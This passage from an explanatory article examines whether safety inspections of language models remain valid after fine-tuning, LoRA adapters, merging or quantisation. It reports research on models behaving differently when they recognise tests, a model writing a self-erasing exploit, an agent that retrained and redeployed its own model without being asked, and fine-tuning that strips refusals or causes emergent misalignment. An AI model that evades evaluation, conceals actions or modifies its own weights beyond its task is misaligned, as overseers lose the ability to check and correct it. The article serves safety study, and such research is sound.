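# Does an inspection of an AI model stay valid when its weights change?

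## What an inspection shows, and about which model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. What a network computes depends on its weights, billions of numbers set by training. Companies, academics and government institutes inspect these models before release. They test the models' answers and, increasingly, also use white-box inspection, which examines the weights and the intermediate results of the computation. Their findings apply to the particular weights they inspected, but those weights can change when developers train a model further, customers adapt it to their own work, or newer versions replace older ones under the same name. Whether a finding still holds after such a change, and how anyone would know, is a question for interpretability (the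 study of what goes on inside neural networks), software verification and, lately, law.

### Weights, activations, checkpoints

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the model's error, and gradient descent moves all the weights slightly that way. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in this process. Fine-tuning continues training from a finished checkpoint on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and a law firm might use it to teach a model to draft contracts.

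Activations are the intermediate numbers that appear while the model processes a text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for the design that nearly all current language models share. The model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector x, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. One part of a layer, the feedforward block, adds

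FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

where W_in and W_out are tables of weights and g is a simple nonlinear function. The two tables stay the same for every input. The vector x and the result g(x W_in) are activations, and they differ from text to text. So an activation depends on the text and on the weights. Change W_in and the same sentence will, in general, produce different activations.

### What inspectors come away with

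A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest probe is a direction w in activation space. It scores an activation h by the dot product w·h, which measures how far h lies along w.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label such as "strategic manipulation".

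Circuits describe how a model computes, not just what it represents. A circuit is a set of components that combines features into a small algorithm. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs. If subtracting it changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that what the vector represents helps cause that behaviour.

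The case for inspecting models has become stronger as they have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the passages in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 where it speculated about being in a test. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. If a model recognises a test, a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

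Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company's published safety report on that model, describes how its researchers used these tools on a frontier system. In 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, they found signs that it took the situation for a test, though its text mostly didn't mention this. When they subtracted three steering directions connected with being tested or watched, misbehaviour rose moderately, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model.

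Anthropic ran the steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that the numbers might not exactly match those for the final model. The card also uses sparse-autoencoder features to examine a session in which the model wrote an exploit that erased itself after running, while features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. That session also came from an earlier version, and Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the final one. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a single layer of a post-training snapshot. Anthropic is open about most of this, and none of it is improper, but readers who want to know about the released model have to assume that findings from one set of weights hold for another.

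### The argument from white-box access

Some researchers think that being able to see inside a network is a reason for confidence about AI in general. Nora Belrose first put the argument in writing in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Parents and teachers, she wrote, work on a black box. They can't see which of a child's neurons are firing, they have no map of the connections, and brain scans give only a coarse picture. Developers have "full read-write access" to everything inside an artificial network. They can use gradient descent to compute exactly how to change each weight to bring about a desired change in behaviour, and nobody can do anything like that to a human brain. Belrose added that it is very hard to hide anything from gradient descent, because the calculation includes all of the network's internal computation. She argued that a secret plan to do harm would therefore be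 exposed and, being useless for the training task, would probably disappear.

Later that year Belrose and Quintin Pope extended the case in an essay called "AI is easy to control", where they put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They also argued that developers can try an intervention on a model many times and reset it after each trial, so the results are reproducible and the model can't adapt to the experimenter.

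The argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. The first is about control. In a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply to the essay, Pope insisted that "white box" had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He meant that optimising a system from the inside controls it better than rewards and punishments from the outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. The second version is about understanding. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations and can run as many controlled interventions as their computing budget allows, while biologists have made great progress with far less.

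Critics mostly accept that developers can inspect a model's weights but dispute how much they can learn from them. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agreed that anyone who trains a language model can view every weight, but thought it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why the model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana". That was a fair description of 2023, but the tools have improved since, and Anthropic's card contains partial answers to harder questions.

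A weight update matters for both versions, so the choice between them makes little difference here. Someone who has understood a mechanism has done so in one checkpoint. Training a good disposition into a model likewise produces one checkpoint that has it, and the next round of training starts from that checkpoint with a different aim.

### What freezing the weights does

Developers have so far kept this problem manageable by freezing a model's weights before it is evaluated. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights stay fixed after the freeze, an outside body such as a national AI safety institute can test the same model that the developer then ships, so its report describes the product. The report stays valid until the next update,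 when somebody should evaluate the model again.

Much later work relies on the same convention. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators take results on the released checkpoint to describe the model that all users face, at any time. Developers also calibrate their monitoring on that checkpoint, including the filters that check a model's inputs or its written reasoning. If the model then changes, a filter may raise false alarms or miss a new kind of failure, so the safeguard can go out of date along with the test. In interpretability, a map of circuits or a list of features also describes a static network, and the Oxford essay finds no mature methods for following those structures through further learning.

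Outsiders also have trouble checking the promise that a model is frozen. The essay concedes in passing that users can't be sure today's model is identical to yesterday's, because providers reveal little about how often they update.

### The problem stated exactly

Write θ for the weights that somebody inspected and u for the weight update, the difference between the new weights and the old. Users then meet

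θ' = θ + u.

An inspection establishes the value of some quantity f at weights θ. For example, f might be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, with f(θ) = 98%. This result tells a user about the updated weights θ' = θ + u only if f stays close to 98% under the kind of update u that actually occurs. Otherwise, somebody has to measure f(θ') afresh, because the 98% describes only the inspected model, which the user may never use.

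Byrnes raised an early form of this objection against the claim about reproducible experiments. If a system learns as it goes along, he wrote, then reading the morning newspaper is enough to throw earlier experiments open to question, because the weights are no longer the same. He had in mind a different, more brain-like kind of AI, and expressly exempted language models, which don't edit their weights while they think. The exemption is narrower than it looks. A language model on the market may learn nothing from its users and still get new weights from its developer or from a customer, and the logic is the same whether u arrives continuously or twice a year. (Continuous learning does make re-inspection much harder to schedule.)

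White-box findings have a further complication, because the instrument was fitted to θ as well. Take the simple probe from above. On an input x its score is w·h_θ(x), where h_θ(x) is the activation that the weights θ produce. After the update, with w left alone, the score moves by exactly

w · (h_θ'(x) − h_θ(x)).

A large change in the activations perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, while a small change along w can move it across the threshold. If a probe for harmful requests stops flagging them after an update, the model may no longer represent harmfulness, or it may represent it as clearly as before but in a slightly different direction. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and only the first would mean that the model had become worse. How often probes keep working after an update has to be measured.

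A developer also cannot leave the safety-relevant part of θ out of the update. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". Training that improves a model's contract drafting acts on the same weights that make it refuse to help with malware.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Many changes to an AI product don't alter the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where new information ends up. In some, it stays in the context window, the text the model is currently working on, and is lost when the session ends. In others, it goes into an external store that lasts between sessions, which is how chatbot memory and document retrieval work. The weights stay fixed in both cases. They change in response to experience only in a further class of systems.

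Developers also use the lighter methods for safety repairs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions behaviour problems that the company largely dealt with by updating its app's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) while it worked on training fixes for future releases.

The question of whether an inspection stays valid when weights change excludes changes to prompts, retrieved documents and memory. A new prompt can make a behavioural test result obsolete, and it changes the activations, since they depend on the input. But the network that turns inputs into activations is still the one the inspectors examined, and the circuits and features they found still describe it, even if the new inputs are unlike any they tried. An operator can also easily undo a change of this kind by deleting a harmful document from a store or restoring the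 previous prompt, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### What an optimist can answer

None of this refutes the argument from white-box access, whose defenders have at least three replies.

After an update, a developer can read the new weights as completely as the old ones and rerun every probe and experiment. Belrose's case rested on fast feedback loops, in which developers notice a fault, correct it and look again, so it doesn't need any single finding to last. Re-inspection might also take little work. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical model in which researchers have identified the fifty features that implement refusal. After an update they would check those fifty, and might catch a decaying mechanism before the model's behaviour changed. As of January 2026, the essay described this as a research gap. Re-inspection also requires that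 whoever relies on the finding knows about the update and can access the new weights. Developers usually can, but outside evaluators often can't, which is why Apollo Research wants them to have the same access as a company's own staff. A single grant of access before release would not cover later versions.

Even a small weight update can change an inspected property f considerably, depending on its direction. For a small update u to the weights θ, f changes by approximately ∇f(θ)·u, where ∇f(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random u is almost at right angles to any given direction, so the product is close to zero. But fine-tuning chooses u to lower the error L on the new task. A single step is roughly u = −η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, so f changes by about −η∇f(θ)·∇L(θ). This change depends on how closely the gradients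 of f and L align, in the same or opposite directions, which can't be determined from the length of u. The efficiency that Belrose admires in gradient descent also allows a short step to change f a lot. Whether it usually does is an empirical question, and the approximation gets worse as the steps add up.

Finally, a difference may be easier to understand than a whole model. Goodfire compares "model diffing", finding out what changed between two versions of a model, to a git diff, which lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Model diffing is attractive because nobody has to know beforehand what to look for. The analogy is imperfect, though, because subtracting one checkpoint from another gives billions of small numbers, which people can't read the way they read code. A useful comparison has to describe changes in features or behaviour, and the tools for finding those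 are imperfect. It also shows only how θ' differs from θ, so it can extend an earlier inspection but can't make up for a poor one.

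## How one inspected model becomes many: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and compressed copies

A model's developer can update its weights, and so can anyone who has downloaded them. Customers can too, if the provider sells training as a service. In one recent experiment, a coding agent updated a model's weights without being asked. Each of them starts from the inspected weights θ and produces a new model that the inspectors never saw.

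### Fine-tuning as a service

In the most closely supervised arrangement, the customer uploads training data, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and hosts the result. Google Cloud describes the output as "a new model" that combines the newly learned parameters with the original model. Its customers can train Gemini on labelled examples or on pairs of better and worse answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring function chosen by the customer determines which ones become more likely. A few dozen prompts can be enough for reinforcement learning. Customers can then tune the tuned model again, so the model in use may be several updates removed from the one Google tested.

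The provider knows about every such model because it ran the fine-tuning job and stores the weights, and it could repeat its inspection. An outside institute that examined the base model has no record of these new models. The customer knows what the training data contained but typically sees only the new model's answers, which rules out white-box inspection.

In 2026 the leading American companies let customers fine-tune mostly their older or smaller models. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there can't start, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers can't create new jobs. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in May, with restricted access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent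 Platform release notes* announce general availability of fine-tuning for three smaller Gemini 3 models in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. The notes also announce several Gemini 4 models in those weeks, but no fine-tuning for them. As of July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model that customers could fine-tune on Amazon's model-hosting service, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024.

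So most customers can't retrain the strongest closed models, which helps anyone relying on an inspection of them. But customers who want their own model can train an open-weight one instead, and cloud companies make this easy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) advertises managed training of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS through an OpenAI-compatible interface.

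### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train them further, on any data, without telling anybody. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that developers generally can't monitor such models centrally and have no reliable way to stop people using or sharing existing copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Training for other purposes can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training.

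One benefit of open weights for inspectors is that any researcher can download a published derived model and examine its activations without the developer's permission. But the researcher has to find the model first, and can't inspect versions that are kept private.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights produces another full-sized model, which is expensive to store and run. Hu and colleagues used GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, to illustrate the problem in *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the most common remedy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. For a table of weights W, the adapted table is

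W' = W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are two thin tables, r is the rank, which sets how thin they are, and α is a constant. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes α as controlling how much the adapter contributes.

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns and the rank is 16. A then has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and it condenses an input of 4096 numbers into 16. B has 4096 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers back into 4096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count, the rank times the sum of the input and output widths. Here that makes

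16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072

numbers in the adapter, against 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 in W, or 0.78%.

This percentage describes the size of the file, not the share of the model that changes. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4096 by 4096 table, and adding that to W generally changes all 16.8 million entries. Because of its low rank, the adapter can respond to at most 16 directions in the layer's input and move the layer's output in at most 16 directions. A shift along a single direction can move a probe's score across its threshold, so a change limited to 16 directions can still invalidate a finding.

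Whoever runs the model can double the adapter's scaling constant α, which doubles the weight update without further training. A report that lists the adapter but not α therefore doesn't fully identify the model.

### Many adapters on one base

Adapters also changed how companies run models. When request number i reaches an adapted layer with input x_i, the server has to compute

W x_i + (α/r) B_i (A_i x_i).

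The first term uses the same W for every request, so the server can process many customers' requests together and keep only one copy of the large table. The second term uses each request's own adapter, and it takes little computation because A_i and B_i are thin.

*S-LoRA* (2023) showed that one machine could serve thousands of adapters. *LoRA Land* (2024) ran a public website with 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on a single graphics processor, loading each adapter from storage when a request for it arrived. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), cloud providers now run hundreds of adapters on clusters of servers. An adapter is usually about 1% of the model's size. In the paper's example, each adapter is 2 GB, so five hundred fill a terabyte. Google also uses adapters, which let it reuse its existing serving infrastructure, according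 to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

Two customers whose requests pass through the same processor at the same moment may be using different models, neither of which was inspected. The operator could still say truthfully that its servers run the inspected base model, and an auditor who compared the base file with the reference checkpoint would find them identical. The auditor would also need to know which adapters the server holds and which one it applied to each request.

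### Two adapters at once, and merged models

Operators can also apply more than one adapter to the same base at once. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixing adapters as an established family of methods for making a model work across tasks. A base model could pass inspection with each of two adapters separately and still fail with both applied together.

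Adapters that pass inspection separately can fail when combined, and one reason is that their losses can add up. Suppose the base model refuses 98% of harmful requests, the minimum to pass is 95%, and each of two adapters lowers that rate by two percentage points. The model passes at 96% with either adapter alone, but if the losses add up, it refuses only 94% with both and fails.

The effects also needn't add up. Take the feedforward block from the previous section, g(x W_in) W_out, and let adapter 1 add D₁ to W_in while adapter 2 adds D₂ to W_out. With both in place, the block's output differs from the base's by the change that adapter 1 causes alone, plus the change that adapter 2 causes alone, plus

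[g(x(W_in + D₁)) − g(x W_in)] D₂.

The bracket is the change that adapter 1 makes to the activations inside the block, and D₂ acts on that change. This term is zero when either adapter is missing, because D₂ is zero without adapter 2 and the bracket is zero without adapter 1. Even a thorough inspection of the model with each adapter separately could not have measured it. A real model has dozens of layers, each passing its altered output to the next, so such interactions multiply.

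The extra term may be small and harmless in many combinations, but the algebra doesn't determine whether it is. Testing would show this for a given pair, but a server with 500 adapters has 124,750 possible pairs, and the strength of each adapter can also vary.

Merging makes a combination permanent. In the simplest form, somebody takes two fine-tuned versions of the same base, multiplies each version's weight update by a chosen factor and adds both results to the original weights. This needs no training data, so the person doing it may know little about how either parent was made. The merged model still has the problem of the extra term, and an inspector who looks up its history has to trace two lines of ancestry. An operator can also merge a single adapter by adding BA to W and saving the result, which is an ordinary full-sized checkpoint with no separate adapter file to show that anything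 changed.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that a model fits on smaller hardware. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one available. In a simple scheme with step size s, a weight w becomes

s · round(w/s).

Rounding to the nearest of 16 values with a step of 0.01 between them turns a weight of 0.0237 into 0.02. The weight update is then the rounding error, which is at most half a step for each weight within the range those values cover.

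Unlike fine-tuning, rounding doesn't steer the weights towards a new task, so there is less reason to expect the update to line up with the direction that would damage a particular finding. This supports carrying inspection results over to quantised copies. But the argument treats the errors as random, and they affect every rounded weight at once, so measurements on actual probes are stronger evidence. *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's note from theCUBE Research, advises companies to test quantised versions independently because their behaviour and security may differ from the original's.

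A third party often does the compressing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses download records from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. One such intermediary, the account lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek, the most downloaded of the original developers, received 9.6%. A compressed copy tends to keep the original's name with a suffix, as in "Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC", which can lead users to assume that Meta's test results for Llama apply to the copy.

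### How many derived models there are

The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research. That is roughly 2,500 new ones a day, though the total includes original models and many that don't generate text. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models in its August report, which Constellation Research quotes. Qwen gained 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Alibaba puts its own total at more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Alibaba and Hugging Face may count differently. The public repositories also leave out the fine-tunes that companies keep private.

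*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies were made directly from the base model. Of these eighteen, only two fine-tunes had descendants of their own, but those lines brought the family to five generations. Across the whole site, only 67% of models had a model card, the document that should describe a model's origin, uses and risks, and the cards tended to get shorter from parent to fine-tuned child. A user several generations down may therefore struggle to find out which inspected model theirs came from and how it was changed along the way.

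These totals overstate the number of models that matter to most people. According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of the repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Inspectors could concentrate on that 1.5%, but it is still around 44,000 of the 2.96 million models, far too many for detailed white-box work. Downloads are also only a rough guide to how many people a model reaches, since a company can download it once and offer it to all its customers.

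### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these cases a person decided to change the model. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular tested whether an AI agent might make that decision itself. The same open-weight model powered both an application that translated plain-language requests into a made-up query language and the coding agent responsible for maintaining that application. At the start, the application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly, but they didn't mention training or replacing the model.

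The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application then ran on the retrained weights, as would every future instance of the agent. Irregular also showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and could lose a refusal it had learned.

The agent could retrain the model because the experiment gave it access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. Many real coding agents have none of these. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the tools and weights, and less often when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment therefore showed that an ordinary repair request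 can end in a new model, but it did not measure how often this happens across companies. Irregular recommends that organisations control whether an agent may modify the model, and that they evaluate and approve any retrained version before deploying it.

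## Small weight updates that change behaviour broadly

Most customers who fine-tune a model only want it to do their own work better, but they can damage its safety training anyway. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They made one pass through each dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama. Before and after training, they gave the models a set of harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

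| Model and training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every data set, so an average refusal rate would not show where the model had become worst. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful replies to 21.8% of the requests, and with 1,000, to 22.1%, four times the original rate.

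Several of the same researchers wrote a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). It recommended that providers warn customers that a base model's guardrails may not survive fine-tuning, and gave the example of a company that adapts a model for a school app without realising that this has removed the safety measures.

Both models are long out of date, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same effect in two newer ones, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training an adapter on school maths problems weakened their refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful material did.

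### Why harmless examples do this

One explanation for the loss of safety is that the training data contains a few unusual examples whose gradients oppose the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the examples that conflicted most with safety, the ones that conflicted least, and a random set. All three did similar damage. Training on a hundred ordinary examples could raise a model's rate of harmful replies from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers had aligned at least some of these models themselves, so a commercial model with heavier safety training might be more resistant.

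To find what had broken, they translated the intermediate activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the words that begin a refusal with those that begin a compliant answer. In the aligned model, refusal scored higher by the last layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. When the researchers copied activations from one checkpoint into the other, the final layer had the most control over which score was higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful replies, with no change to the weights. The fine-tuned model therefore still had the signal to refuse, and an inspector who checked only for that signal would have passed the model even though it no longer acted on it.

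Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how an update finds its way to the sensitive weights. For a small weight update u, they approximate the loss of a safety skill as

½ uᵀF u,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers on safety prompts react to movement in each direction. A few directions dominate F. A random u of length η in n dimensions would on average cost only η²·Tr(F)/2n (Tr(F) is the sum of F's diagonal entries), since it almost entirely misses those few directions.

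Springer and colleagues grant that the first steps of fine-tuning may miss the directions in which weight changes most affect safety. But the slope of the fine-tuning error changes as the weights move, which can turn later updates towards these directions. Under their conditions, the part of the update that lies along these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of that part, so at least as fast as t⁴. If it grew exactly as t⁴, a developer who tested the model a tenth of the way through training would see one ten-thousandth of the final damage. The result covers only early training, and it assumes a coupling between the new task and the safety directions whose strength has to be measured in each model.

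### Emergent misalignment

Inspectors routinely measure refusals, so they can notice when refusals weaken. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a change that such tests can miss. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The resulting models wrote insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

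Their main test consisted of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the reported rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

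Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. In one, the models learned from secure answers to the same requests. In the other, they learned from the same insecure code, but the users had given a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions, as insecure code does when nothing in the user's request explains it.

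Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong signal. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their responses to harmful requests changed little. If the inspected quantity f is the refusal rate, f(θ') can be close to f(θ) even when the updated model advises someone short of money to rob a bank.

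Insecure code is one of many triggers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. They also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores for its own attempts, with no bad examples written by others, which suggests that little information is needed to cause the effect.

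### How small the update can be

Later work used the smallest possible LoRA adapter, rank 1, in which the two thin tables are a single column and a single row. For the 4096 by 4096 table used earlier, that means 8,192 trained numbers, or 0.05% of the table's size. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter was enough to misalign Qwen2.5-14B broadly, and Rao and colleagues got the same result with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice.

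Rao's team couldn't confirm one of the earlier findings, that the adapter's direction turned suddenly when the model became misaligned. Such a turn would have been a convenient way to detect misalignment. In the replication, it appeared in the first phase of training but not in later phases, and it didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

### Persona directions

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad code can also make it misbehave when asked about history or money. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 to see whether it misbehaved. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was one they named the "toxic persona".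 Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

The usual interpretation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its first training texts, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the kind of character who would give them. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which fits this interpretation. The toxic-persona feature could also become more active before sampled answers showed any misalignment. Other researchers have since used persona directions to screen training data.

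Giordani (2025) proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning instead erodes earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return. Drake and Eberstadt compared the two accounts in Qwen2.5-32B. They measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved back towards the version without chat and safety training, and how far along a persona direction. All the fine-tuned chat models had moved back by about the same amount, whether they had learned secure or insecure code. Only those with an adapter trained on insecure code had clearly moved towards the persona. General erosion therefore wasn't enough to cause misalignment in these models, though the researchers don't claim to have settled the question for other models.

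They also tested whether the direction caused the misalignment or only accompanied it. Adding it to a model that shared only the first stage of training with the source model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction cut the rate from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But the directions derived from bad code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice overlapped only weakly, so an inspector who monitors one known persona direction could miss a model that has moved along another.

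Inspecting the original model may still help predict where misalignment will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards.

### A case where the adapter did more than full fine-tuning

Retraining all of a model's weights can misalign it less than training an adapter does. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original 6,000 insecure examples, either with a rank-32 adapter or by full fine-tuning, for the same number of steps. Over four runs of each, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with the adapter and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model's rate was no different from that of its secure-code control.

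The gap varied with the rank of the adapter. The table below gives results from single runs, along with the cosine between the average shift in the model's activations and the persona direction. A cosine of 1 means the shift pointed exactly along that direction, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
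| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

Full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far in total as the rank-1 adapter did, but misaligned the model far less. The positive cosines need some caution because the researchers measured them on the same answers they had used to derive the direction. On 200 unrelated answers, the chat model's cosines were all negative, between −0.03 and −0.08 for the adapters and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. The order stayed the same, but the negative values contradict the claim that adapters move this model towards the persona.

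Drake and Eberstadt think that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, which full fine-tuning can do, so training instead makes the model act like a character who would write such code anyway. They also tested whether the full update was too large to produce misalignment, by penalising distance from the original weights. Misalignment stayed near 1% or below at every penalty strength, and a strong enough penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code.

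Full fine-tuning isn't safe either. When the same researchers used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers and the adapter about 25%. The pattern across ranks didn't appear in the 7-billion and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, and in one of five runs at 32 billion the adapter didn't misalign the chat model at all. For refusals, the order can reverse. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early damage from ordinary fine-tuning, though less so as the data grew. A provider therefore can't decide which fine-tuned models to inspect from the number of weights a customer trains or how far those weights move.

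### Tasks, topics and teachers

The content of the training data gives a better idea of where to look. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three request topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned each model on bad answers from one of the twelve combinations, then tested it on all twelve.

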